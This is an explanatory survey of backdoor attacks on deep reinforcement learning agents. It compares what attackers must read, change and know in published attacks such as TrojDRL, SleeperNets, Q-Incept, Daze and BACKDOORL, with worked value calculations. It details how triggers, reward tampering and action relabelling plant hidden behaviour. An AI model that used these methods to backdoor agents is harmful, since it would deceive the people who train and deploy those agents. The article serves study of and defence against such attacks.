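# What an Attacker Must Control to Plant a Backdoor in a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent

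## How an agent learns online and what a backdoor changes

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts and receives a number that scores the result. It is never shown the right answer, but over many attempts its behaviour shifts toward whatever earns a higher total score. Engineers have used these methods to play video games, move robot hands and steer simulated cars. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers to choose actions or estimate how good they are.

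An attacker backdoors an agent by tampering with its training. The agent behaves normally until a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, appears in its observations. It then takes an action the attacker also chose, called the target action, regardless of the consequences. The attacker usually tampers with the data the agent learns from, so understanding these attacks requires some idea of what those data are and how they move through training.

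### States, rewards and values

The environment may be a game emulator, a physics simulator or the real world. At each time step it is in some state, which includes everything that matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation of that state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. This is called a transition, and it is usually recorded as (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. The policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An agent that learns online generates its own training data by acting, and its policy changes as the data come in.

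An agent's observation may not reveal the full state of its environment. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network whose only input was screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked four at a time. It had no access to the emulator's internal state. Theorists often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state, which gives the standard model called a Markov decision process, and papers on backdoors mostly write "state" for both. The difference matters for backdoors because a trigger can change the observation alone. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), which first demonstrated a backdoor attack on a leading deep reinforcement learning algorithm, used a 3-by-3 grey square in the corner of the game image as the trigger. The square did not affect the ball or the paddle, so a triggered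 state is the same situation observed with the trigger added.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task could go on forever, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon (Kevin Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the task ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9 the agent plans as though it had about ten steps left, and with γ = 0.99 about a hundred.

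Two further quantities turn returns into decisions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

V is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Many algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Whether an action becomes more likely therefore depends on how it compares with the other actions in the same state. If they all have equally high Q, none has an advantage, and the agent learns no preference.

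An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. A false reward in one state can therefore change the estimated values of the states that come before it.

### One training step, and where someone could alter it

A single step of training runs roughly as follows.

1. The environment produces a state and the agent receives an observation. An attacker who can write to this channel can add the trigger before the policy runs.
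2. The policy picks an action, the chosen action. An attacker who sits between the policy and the environment can swap it for another, so that the executed action differs from the chosen one.
3. The environment carries out the executed action and moves to its next state. An attacker who controls the environment can change what the action does, and so which state follows.
4. A reward arrives, and an attacker who can reach it can raise or lower it. The reward often comes from a different piece of software. As Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out, the widely used robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, while code outside the simulator computes the reward.
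5. The training program stores the transition. An attacker with write access to this memory can change the record afterwards, including the recorded action, which then no longer matches what happened.
6. The learning algorithm reads stored transitions and adjusts the network's weights.

Attackers differ in which of these points they can reach and whether they must act during the episode or can wait until it ends.

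Most of these attacks leave the last step unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues, for instance, did not let their attacker change the learning algorithm or the network architecture. A later attack, BackdooRL (2021), did assume total control of the training procedure, but an attacker with that much control has little need to design the poisoned data carefully.

Tampering with data is enough because the algorithm has no other evidence of what happened. In the method of Mnih and colleagues, each update takes a stored transition and computes a target, which is the recorded reward plus γ times the highest Q the network currently assigns to any action in the recorded next state. The update then moves the network's estimate for the recorded action toward that target. If the record pairs an action with an outcome that another action caused, the recorded action gets the credit.

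### Fresh data and replayed data

Algorithms differ in how long they keep a transition. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), works in rounds. In each round, several copies of the current policy run for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action they took. It makes several passes over that batch to update the network, then collects a new batch with the new policy. This is on-policy learning, which means the data come from the policy that is being improved. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls the short-lived store that holds each batch a rollout buffer. A3C, the algorithm that Kiourti and colleagues attacked, is also on-policy. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how it runs many agents in parallel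 on separate copies of the environment, which provides varied data without keeping old experience.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues stores every transition in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in their experiments, and at each step it learns from a random batch of 32. Much of that batch comes from older versions of the policy, so the learning is off-policy. Random draws break up the strong similarity between neighbouring frames. They also dampen a feedback loop that on-policy learners are prone to. If moving left currently looks best, most new data come from the left-hand side of the screen, and the next update is based on those data.

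For an attacker, the main difference is how long a false record stays in use. If DQN trains on one batch of 32 for every new transition, it uses each record in a full replay buffer about 32 times on average before a newer one overwrites it, and those uses are spread over a long stretch of training. PPO uses a false record for a few passes over one batch and then discards it, so the attacker has to keep supplying new ones, and the policy changes in the meantime. Both designs leave a gap between collecting data and learning from them. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes a finished episode as going either into the replay buffer, as in DQN, or straight into the evaluation of the policy, as in PPO.

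### The two aims of a backdoor

Let M be the task the victim wants solved, and let δ be the function that adds the trigger to a state. Write a⁺ for the target action, π for the policy the victim would have got from honest training, and π⁺ for the policy that comes out of the tampered training. Rathbun and colleagues state the attacker's first aim, attack success, as

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big]$$

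or in words: across all states, make the agent as likely as possible to take the target action once the trigger is there. The second aim, which the literature calls stealth, is

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\,\lvert V^M_{\pi^+}(s) - V^M_{\pi}(s)\rvert\,\big]$$

This keeps the backdoored agent's value in the unmodified task as close as possible to that of an agent trained without the attack. A victim who tests the agent without the trigger should see a normal score and will probably deploy it.

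An agent cannot be expected to match a target value exactly when its actions are continuous, such as how hard to accelerate. For these actions, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues replace the probability in the first aim with the expected distance between the agent's action and the target action.

Experimenters report slightly looser measures than these formulas. The attack success rate is how often the trained agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, and the benign return is the total reward it earns when the trigger is absent. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, averaged both measures over 100 episodes and five training runs with different random seeds. The second formula compares the two policies state by state, whereas benign return is one total per episode, counted from the start. An agent that had become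 worse in rarely visited states could therefore still have a normal benign return.

A backdoor can also have a high attack success rate and still do little damage. In the game Breakout, the paddle can often stand still for several steps without missing the ball, so an agent that reliably stands still on command may lose few points. Kiourti and colleagues originally defined the attacker's goal by damage. The backdoored agent should score about as well as a normal agent when the trigger is absent, and as badly as possible when it is present. They also built an untargeted version, in which the trigger makes the agent act almost at random. Later work has mostly used a single fixed target action, which gives the attacker more predictable control.

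The two aims conflict because one network has to meet both. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps in which the attacker inserts the trigger. Raising it gives the agent more practice with the trigger, which tends to increase attack success, but leaves it less undisturbed practice at its real task.

### What does not count as a backdoor

Test-time attacks target a policy that has finished training, and they leave the network's weights unchanged. The best known use adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a neural network err. Others interfere with a deployed agent's surroundings or with the commands it sends to its motors. In all of these, the attacker exploits an existing weakness or overrides the agent's actions directly, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness in advance and later only has to show the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues make this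 distinction and add the condition that a normally trained agent should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. If a grey square in the corner made every agent perform badly, its effect would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Other attackers poison training but use no trigger. In what Rathbun and colleagues call policy replacement, the attacker wants the agent to learn a different policy altogether. This does not meet the stealth aims described above, because the changed behaviour is always present and an ordinary test of the agent has a fair chance of exposing it.

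### A task with two actions

The 2025 paper by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato includes a task small enough to work out by hand. The agent begins in a state called Start and has two actions. The ordinary action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent receives a reward of +1 on every later step, forever. The target action ends the episode with a reward of 0.

Take γ = 0.9. Prosper is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From Start those rewards lie one step further off, so

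$$Q(\text{Start}, \text{ordinary}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad Q(\text{Start}, \text{target}) = 0$$

In general the ordinary action is worth γ/(1 − γ). An honestly trained agent learns to take it every time.

Now put the trigger on Start. The real consequences of the two actions stay as they were, so an agent that learned the truth about triggered Start would also arrive at 9 and 0, and would ignore the trigger. To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to bring about the first of these inequalities without disturbing the second:

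$$Q(\delta(\text{Start}), \text{target}) > Q(\delta(\text{Start}), \text{ordinary})$$

$$Q(\text{Start}, \text{ordinary}) > Q(\text{Start}, \text{target})$$

The attacker must shift the comparison between the two actions by more than 9, whether the target action ends up looking better than 9, the ordinary action ends up looking worse than 0, or the two cross somewhere in between. That threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. It is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 99 at γ = 0.99, although no single reward in the task exceeds 1.

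The attacker must also leave the agent's behaviour at ordinary Start unchanged. The same weights produce the agent's behaviour with and without the trigger, so training on triggered Start can also change what the agent does at ordinary Start if the network does not distinguish the two. The proofs in *SleeperNets* therefore assume that triggered states never occur naturally in the task, although Rathbun, Amato and Oprea note that an attack can still work in practice if they are rare. A larger task adds another problem, because states leading up to a triggered one take on part of its altered value. If the attacker succeeds, the agent collects its full 9 in every ordinary test and loses all of it when the trigger appears at Start.

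## What a description of attacker access has to state

To backdoor the agent at Start, an attacker has to shift the comparison between two actions by more than 9. An attacker who can set rewards freely can do this with one large reward, but one who controls only the picture on the screen may well be unable to do it at all.

Papers often describe the attacker's access in a word such as "strong" or "black-box", but the same word can mean different things in different papers. To compare two attacks, a reader needs answers to five questions.

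1. Which training signals can the attacker change?
2. Which can it observe?
3. When does it make its changes?
4. How large can each change be, and how often can the attacker make one?
5. What does the attacker already know about the task and the learning algorithm?

Write access is the ability to change a signal, and read access is the ability to observe it. The attacker's access level consists of both, together with the timing and the limits. Prior knowledge is separate from access to the training run, but it can replace some of that access. For example, an attacker who already knows which actions are bad does not have to observe the rewards to find out.

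### Answers that are too coarse

A description that gives an attacker "write access to observations" also has to state which parts of the observation the attacker can change. A robot's observation often combines a camera image with other readings, such as its own speed. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which includes tests on a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3, points out that real attackers can often change only part of this. For example, a printed pattern on a wall changes the image but not the other readings.

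Read access is easy to overlook because papers tend to list what the attacker changes. In TrojDRL's weak attack, when the trigger is present, the attacker gives a reward of +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. The attacker must therefore see the action, but never alters it. SleeperNets also checks each recorded action before setting the reward, yet Rathbun and colleagues left its "action" column blank when they compared attacks in 2024. That column makes sense only as a list of write access.

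A description of attacker access has to state which parts of training the access covers. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states in Breakout, or 0.025%. The attack worked when they spread the poisoned states evenly over training, but failed when they poisoned only the first, middle or last 20,000 states. All four attacks had the same poisoning rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how much worse off an attacker is with access for only one short stretch.

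Limits on the size of the attacker's changes can matter just as much. SleeperNets changes observations and rewards. In 2024, with no bound on the rewards it could set, its attack success rate was 100% on Highway Merge, a simplified driving task. In later tests, Rathbun and colleagues kept every altered reward within the range the task had produced so far. The success rate on Highway Merge was then 1.5%, even with the trigger in 10% of training steps.

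The frequency of an attacker's changes is hard to compare across papers because their poisoning rates count different steps. For SleeperNets and Daze, the rate counts steps that contain the trigger. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward of the step before each of these, so it can alter almost twice as many records as the rate implies. Daze, a malicious-simulator attack (Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), also overrides the agent's actions in some further steps. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, it did this in 0.3% of steps, on top of a poisoning rate of 1%. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts every step in which the observation, action or reward differs from the original, so a budget of 1% allows fewer changes under its definition than under the others.

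### Weak and strong, black-box and white-box

TrojDRL specifies exactly which signals its weak and strong attackers change. The weak attacker changes the reward and the state the agent observes, and the strong attacker also changes the action. The same split applies to the untargeted attack, except that the strong attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one.

In the first version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues describe the strong attacker as a company that trains the agent for the victim. The weak attacker has built or tampered with the environment, while the victim runs the training and can monitor it. The final version also labels the strong attacker "white-box", with access to the agent's model, and the weak one "black-box", with access only to the environment.

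The strong attack replaces observations, actions and rewards without using the network's weights or gradients, although these labels suggest that it uses the weights. The first version of the paper explains the weak attacker's lack of access to the model as an inability to modify the action the model selects, which is probably all the label was meant to convey.

Other papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, call an attacker white-box if it has full information about the task, the learner's algorithm, the learner's earlier policies, or all three. Their black-box attacker starts with none of this information and relies on what it observes during training. It also changes the agent's actions, which TrojDRL's black-box attacker cannot do. *Provably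 Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the labels in much the same way.

BadRL uses "black-box" in a further sense, to mean that the attacker knows neither the victim's algorithm nor the exact task. But the attacker has unlimited use of a simulator of the clean task before the attack begins, and in the strong version it also overrides the agent's actions. It uses the simulator to estimate the Q-value of each action, then inserts the trigger only where the target action would most reduce the agent's expected return. In terms of the five questions, BadRL needs a good deal of prior knowledge, or at least the means to acquire it.

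Rathbun and colleagues objected that an attacker is unlikely to have such a simulator when the victim's task is proprietary. That seems right for a private trading system, but it applies less to the Atari games in BadRL's experiments, which anyone can download. BadRL also tunes its trigger with gradients of the policy network, and the threat model leaves open whether these come from the victim's network or from one the attacker trained in the simulator. This gap may matter more than the simulator assumption, because the attacker also needs read access to the victim's weights if the gradients come from the victim's network.

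### An attacker who runs the training

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker the most access. The attacker is a malicious developer who can depart from normal training in any way, and the victim either pays this developer to train an agent or downloads a finished one. The attack targets two-player games. The developer trains one agent to win and another to lose as fast as possible, then records games in which a script switches from the first to the second when the trigger appears. The developer then trains a new network to imitate these recordings.

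Here the developer can read and write everything, at any time and without limit, and has complete knowledge of the task and the learner. The only constraint is the victim's inspection. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim would notice a suspicious branch in a program but cannot find a backdoor in a network's weights, so the developer delivers a network instead of the script.

After delivery, the attacker can influence what the agent sees only by playing against it. The trigger is an action by the opposing player (standing still, in the experiments). An attacker can therefore have total control of training but very limited access at deployment, so a threat model has to describe the two separately.

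### During the episode or after it

Rathbun and colleagues introduced the distinction between inner-loop and outer-loop attacks in 2024. An inner-loop attacker acts during the episode. It sees the current state before the agent does and immediately decides whether to add the trigger. Once the agent has picked an action, the attacker can set the reward, and in some attacks it can replace the action first. It makes these choices without knowing how the episode will turn out. An outer-loop attacker waits for the episode to end, reads the whole record, and changes selected steps before the algorithm learns from them.

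In an inner-loop attack, the agent sees the trigger when it chooses an action. In an outer-loop attack, the agent plays the episode on clean observations and the attacker adds the trigger to the record afterwards, so the agent chose the action stored with a triggered state without seeing the trigger. An outer-loop attacker works after the episode is over, so it cannot change the actions the agent executed, but it can see which steps led to high returns.

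TrojDRL, BadRL and Daze are inner-loop attacks. SleeperNets and Q-Incept, the 2025 attack built on inception, are outer-loop attacks. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues held that both kinds need the same access to the training process, but they had qualified that view by 2026.

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who perturbs observations and edits the transitions in the agent's replay buffer, adjusting the false reward as training goes on. The paper calls this less restrictive than earlier assumptions because it requires no particular algorithm, network or settings, but that claim is about what the attacker must know. UNIDOOR requires more write access than SleeperNets because it also changes recorded actions. The attacker must also estimate upper and lower bounds on the agent's normal score to judge how training is going.

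Kiourti and colleagues call TrojDRL "open-loop" because the attacker chooses in advance the steps at which to insert the trigger. The term is unrelated to the distinction between inner-loop and outer-loop attacks. TrojDRL and BadRL are both inner-loop attacks, but a BadRL attacker uses the current state to decide at each step whether to insert the trigger.

### Chosen, executed and recorded actions

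Most threat models list "the action" as a single signal, although the chosen, executed and recorded actions can differ. The task with Start and Prosper shows why this matters. Suppose the agent, at Start, chooses the ordinary action, and the attacker leaves all rewards alone. With γ = 0.9 the possible records are these:

| What the attacker changes | Executed action | Recorded action | What the record implies |
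|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary | Ordinary | The ordinary action is worth 9 |
| Executed and recorded action | Target | Target | The target action is worth 0 |
| Executed action only | Target | Ordinary | The ordinary action is worth 0 |
| Recorded action only | Ordinary | Target | The target action is worth 9 |

Changing the executed and recorded action together produces a true record, because the agent did take the target action and the episode did end. The other two changes produce false records, one making the ordinary action look bad and the other making the target action look good.

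TrojDRL's strong attack uses forced action manipulation, so the training record shows the action that was actually executed. The policy picks an action, the attacker replaces it, the environment generates a reward for the replacement, and the network update uses the replacement too. BadRL's strong attack follows the same order. TrojDRL's attacker alternates between substituting the target action and some other action, so that it can reward the target action and punish the other.

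The published pseudocode for TrojDRL contains a mistake in how it sets rewards. One line changes the reward only when the agent takes the target action, which would remove the −1 penalty that the text and a separate reward function give for every other action. The text is the better guide, because the attack failed in Breakout when Kiourti and colleagues used only the +1 reward for the target action.

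In action poisoning, the attack studied by Liu and Lai, the attacker sits between the agent and the environment and changes only the executed action. The agent does not know this and credits the outcome to the action it chose. The attacker uses no trigger and aims to impose a whole policy, so this is policy replacement, not a backdoor. Cui and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a precedent for the BadRL attacker's power to override actions. An important difference is that BadRL's learner stores the replacement action, while Liu and Lai's learner stores its original choice.

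Daze also changes only the executed action. If the agent does not take the target action in a triggered state, the simulator executes random actions for a while, but the victim's training program still records the actions the agent chose.

Q-Incept changes only the recorded action, not the one executed in the environment. Its attacker takes a finished episode, adds the trigger to selected steps, and relabels the action as the target action where it estimates that the original action was good. In the proofs behind the attack, however, the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state, and the environment carries out the best available action instead. The record looks the same in both cases, with a triggered state, the target action and a good outcome. But the version in the proofs requires control over executed actions, which Rathbun and colleagues say their attacker does not have,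 so the algorithm is the better basis for judging how realistic Q-Incept is.

### Nine attacks compared

No two of these attackers have the same access.

| Attack | Can change | Must also read | When | Limits | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, weak TrojDRL | Observation, reward | Chosen action | During the episode | Fixed number of steps, rewards of ±1 | None |
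| Kiourti and colleagues, strong TrojDRL | Observation, reward, executed and recorded action together | Nothing more | During the episode | As for the weak attack | None |
| Cui and colleagues, strong BadRL | As for strong TrojDRL | Current state | During the episode | Share of steps with any change | Simulator of the clean task |
| Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets | Stored observation and reward | Whole episode | After the episode | Share of steps, no bound on rewards | None |
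| Rathbun and colleagues, Q-Incept | Stored observation, reward and recorded action | Whole episode | After the episode | Share of steps, rewards within the observed range | None |
| Ma and colleagues, UNIDOOR | Observation, stored transitions including the recorded action | Replay buffer | Once transitions are in the buffer | None in the threat model | Estimated bounds on the normal score |
| Liu and Lai, black-box action poisoning | Executed action | State, chosen action, reward | During the episode | No fixed limit, but the attacker tries to make few changes | None |
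| Rathbun and colleagues, Daze | Observation, executed action | Chosen action | During the episode | Share of triggered steps, plus the steps with random actions | None |
| Wang and colleagues, BACKDOORL | Everything, including the learning algorithm | Everything | Any time before delivery | The program must look normal | Complete |

### When the attacker cannot change rewards

TrojDRL's weak attacker has "access to the environment". In an Atari game, that includes the reward, because the emulator supplies the score. In MuJoCo and PyBullet, the victim's own code computes the reward, so the simulator's developer can read the chosen action and change the observation and the executed action, but cannot read or change the reward.

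A developer in that position cannot carry out the weak TrojDRL attack, but can control what the environment executes, which the weak attacker cannot. Access levels therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

The developer can still affect rewards indirectly. When Daze makes a robot move at random, the robot usually ends up somewhere worse, and the victim's code computes a lower reward. The term "write access" is more useful if it covers only cases where the attacker sets the value of the signal itself. If it also covered indirect effects, almost any change to what the environment does would count as write access to rewards.

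Daze also complicates the idea of an executed action. If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the simulator removes the trigger and returns the same state without advancing, so the environment never executes the action that the agent chose and recorded. The victim's code must still compute a reward for that step.

An attacker may also be able to compute a signal without reading it. A developer who knew the victim's reward formula could calculate the rewards from the states, which would be prior knowledge rather than read access but would have much the same effect. Rathbun and colleagues exclude this case by supposing that the developer can assume nothing about the victim's task. A real attacker might know more than that if the task is a popular benchmark with a published reward formula.

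Liu and Lai's black-box attacker, by contrast, can read rewards but not alter them. It needs to find the worst action in each state so that it can sometimes substitute that action when the agent departs from the desired policy. A white-box attacker calculates the worst action from its knowledge of the task, whereas the black-box attacker estimates it from the rewards it observes. Estimation takes time and extra interference, and the bound that Liu and Lai prove on the number of changed actions includes an additional term for it. In a small simulated task with ten states and five actions, the black-box attack nearly matched the white-box one over a billion episodes. Both attackers alter only the executed action, but the black-box attacker also needs read access to rewards to make its estimates.

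## Changing only what the agent observes

An attacker might only be able to add the trigger to some observations. The environment still carries out the action the agent chose, and the training program still records the true reward. An agent that learns correctly from those records has no reason to take the target action, so this attacker must exploit errors in how the agent learns.

### Why a trigger alone creates no incentive

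At Start, with γ = 0.9, the ordinary action is worth 9 and the target action is worth 0. To make the agent prefer the target action, the attacker must change this difference by more than 9, but adding the trigger doesn't change it. A higher poisoning rate doesn't help, because visiting Start with the trigger more often only makes the agent's estimates of these two values more accurate.

The same holds in any task where the trigger hides nothing, so that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. Rewards and next states depend on the real situation, which the trigger leaves alone. If Q* is the value of an action when the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, then for every state and action

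$$Q^*(\delta(s), a) = Q^*(s, a)$$

and the best action with the trigger is the best action without it.

The argument assumes that the attacker places the trigger without knowing how the step will turn out. In a task that involves chance, an attacker who added the trigger only when the outcome was lucky would leave every record true but make their average misleading. This problem doesn't arise in Start, which involves no chance.

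Agents that learn by imitation lack this protection. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small red patch to frames of a racing game in which the demonstrator was already accelerating, without changing any actions. Marking 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, made the trained network accelerate about 96% of the time when the patch was present, compared with 31% when they used no patch. The patch helped the network predict the demonstrator's action, which was all it was trained to do, whereas a reinforcement learner also learns from the reward that follows an action.

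### Messages the agent could safely ignore

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, studied an attacker with even less access. The attacker can only append a few numbers, called a message, to the agent's observation, and cannot see the agent's actions or weights. Throughout a training run, the same state always comes with the same message. The agent still sees the whole state, and the message does not directly affect the rewards or the next state. In game theory, "cheap talk" is communication with no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

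Their examples include interactive billboards in the background of driving data, tags on content that a recommender system learns from, and orders placed far from the current price in a financial market. In each case, an outsider controls a part of the input that the agent doesn't need.

Lu and colleagues proved two limits on this attacker. The first applies to a tabular learner, which keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message. If the learner's starting policy is the same for every message, the attacker's choice of messages has no effect on the learner's behavior during training.

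To see why, take two identical learners and train one with messages f and the other with messages g. The first sees only pairs (s, f(s)), and the second sees only pairs (s, g(s)). They start with the same action probabilities in every state, so they are equally likely to see any given sequence of states, actions and rewards. The same sequence produces the same updates to the matching entries, so the two learners still behave alike after each update, and the same argument applies to the next one.

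A tabular learner is also a poor target for a backdoor. If the attacker sends a new message at deployment, the agent looks up a table entry that training never updated, so it acts as it did before training, perhaps at random, regardless of what messages the attacker sent earlier.

The second result covers any learner that is certain to reach an optimal policy in every Markov decision process. A state with a message attached is simply a larger state, so the guarantee still applies. The optimal values in the enlarged task satisfy

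$$Q^*(s, f(s), a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', f(s'), a')\big]$$

Neither r nor s′ depends on the message, so deleting f(s) and f(s′) gives the equation for the original task. The learner's optimal return is therefore the same as it would be without messages.

This result doesn't limit how long learning takes, so messages can still slow it down. It also covers only the pairs (s, f(s)) that occur in training, but a backdoor depends on what the agent does when the attacker later sends a message other than f(s).

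Neither result applies to a deep reinforcement learning agent. It has no separate entry for each state and message, and PPO with a neural network has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum. The same weights determine the agent's behaviour for every state and message, so an update made in one state also changes what it does in others, including combinations it has never encountered. The attacker has to influence the agent through this generalisation.

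### Disrupting training

In the first experiments, Lu and colleagues optimised the messages to lower the victims' average reward during training. The victims learned with PPO on three small control tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a pole upright) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target). These victims did much worse than victims that received only zeros or the output of a random, fixed network. When Lu and colleagues optimised the messages to help instead, the victims learned faster.

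Measurements in Cartpole support the explanation based on generalisation. Weight updates from early in an episode interfered with those from the end when the messages were hostile, but the two reinforced each other when the messages were helpful.

Lu and colleagues also tried an attacker that learned alongside the victim. Unlike the fixed attacker, it could vary its messages at random and change its strategy during training, but the victim eventually learned to ignore it. The fixed messages did more harm because Lu and colleagues had chosen them for their effect over a whole training run.

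### Controlling the agent after training

Poor learning is not a backdoor. For that, Lu and colleagues used two attacker networks. One sends messages while the victim trains, and the other takes over once training is finished. They optimised the pair together, in repeated rounds:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of both attacker networks.
2. For each copy, train a new victim from scratch on its own task and its own rewards, with the training-time messages attached.
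3. Stop the victim's learning, switch to the deployment-time messages, and score how well the victim now serves the attacker's goal.
4. Move both attacker networks toward the copies that scored well, and begin again with new victims.

This method, called evolution strategies, uses only the final scores. It doesn't need to trace how each message affected thousands of weight updates.

The attacker used the messages to steer the agent toward varying goals, rather than to trigger a single target action. In Cartpole the goal was to bring the cart to a randomly chosen point, in Pendulum to hold the pole at a random angle, and in Reacher to move the arm to a random point instead of the victim's own target.

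Lu and colleagues tested the finished deployment-time attackers on ten victims per task that the attackers had not encountered before. They compared the attackers with an agent trained with PPO to pursue the attacker's goals directly, with no victim in between. They describe the attackers' control as near-optimal in all three tasks, though they only plot the scores and give no success rates.

It is less clear how much of this control came from the messages sent during training. If an attacker could steer the victim through an unused input even without tampering with its training, the victim would have a weakness but not a planted backdoor. To test whether the tampering mattered, Lu and colleagues trained some victims with random messages and then let a new attacker practise on each finished victim. In Reacher, even this attacker could not reach the best score, so the tampering must have made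 a difference. In Pendulum, the tampering gave the messages a wider range of effects on the victim's actions and made those effects more consistent across victims. Lu and colleagues give no comparable evidence for Cartpole.

The experiment also provides little evidence about stealth. The victims trained for their own rewards, but the attacker was scored only on its own goal, so the attack was not optimised to preserve the victims' ordinary performance.

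### Little access, much knowledge

Lu and colleagues present their attacker as having close to the minimum access that could have any effect. This fairly describes what the attacker can change, but the message was not small compared with the rest of the input. In Cartpole, it added two numbers to the four already in the state.

To practise, the attacker needs a copy of the task, the victim's reward function and learning algorithm, and probably its settings and network design. The Cartpole experiments used 8,388,608 practice victims but took only two hours on four graphics processors, because each victim was a tiny network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The deployment-time attack on Reacher took 20 hours. Practising against an agent that takes days to train would need far more computing time. The ten test victims came from the same set-up as the practice ones, so the results don't show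 how well the attack works when the attacker guesses the victim's settings wrong.

The attacker must also keep its access after training. Its messages during deployment depend on the current state and goal, so it must read the state and write to the channel at every step, which an attacker who can only put up a fixed sign cannot do.

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes an attack that alters the pixels a DQN agent sees while it learns Pong, but not the score. DQN computes its targets partly from the next observation, so an altered image can distort the estimated value of an action even when the reward is correct. The attacker knew the reward function and trained a replica of the victim's network to work out which pixels to change. The attack kept the victim losing but did not plant a trigger.

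Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor by changing only the agent's observations in *Execute Order 66*. Their attacker makes faint changes to training images, chosen so that the weight update the agent computes from its unaltered rewards also makes the target action more likely when a watermark appears. The agent never learns that the target action brings reward. The attack relies on every update affecting behaviour in many states at once, and the altered images need not contain the watermark.

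In Breakout, Foley and colleagues changed 5% of the training data, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. When the watermark was present, the trained PPO agents gave the target action an average probability of 97% to 99.5%, depending on the action. Their ordinary play was only slightly worse. The attack harmed ordinary play more in Seaquest, a harder game with 18 actions. When the cue was one particular game state, the attack made the agent move left there 93% of the time, but the agent's average score fell from about 1,700 to 950.

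The attacker needs read access to the victim's weights throughout training, because each change to an observation has to suit the current weights. It also has to know the rewards, since the agent's updates depend on them. When Foley and colleagues computed the changes on a different agent, the victim never chose the intended action, even with all of the training data altered. They suspect that the two agents had started from different random weights and were at different stages of training.

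Behzadan and Munir had more success with a replica, but theirs learned from the victim's own observations during training, and they only needed the victim to play badly. Making an agent take one particular action on cue probably requires a replica that matches the victim much more closely.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 is known to plant a backdoor in a game-playing or control agent during online training by changing observations alone. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) lists what five training-time attacks modify, and none of the five modifies only the state. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how backdoors interact with techniques that keep a network able to learn, and all four attacks it uses pair the trigger with altered rewards.

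The recent attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* is only an apparent exception, because it requires far more access than its threat model includes. Under that threat model, the attacker cannot change the reward function and only inserts visual triggers into a small share of the training data. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on a real robot, but its training procedure also changes the learning algorithm by adding an objective that pushes the policy toward the target action whenever the trigger is present.

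Daze also leaves rewards unchanged, but it changes the actions the environment executes. Rathbun and colleagues, who introduced it, wrote that all earlier backdoor attacks critically assume the attacker has access to rewards. That is true of the three attacks they compared Daze with, but it is too broad for the whole field. Foley and colleagues had already planted a backdoor without altering any rewards, and Lu and colleagues had gained control of trained agents without altering or observing the victim's rewards.

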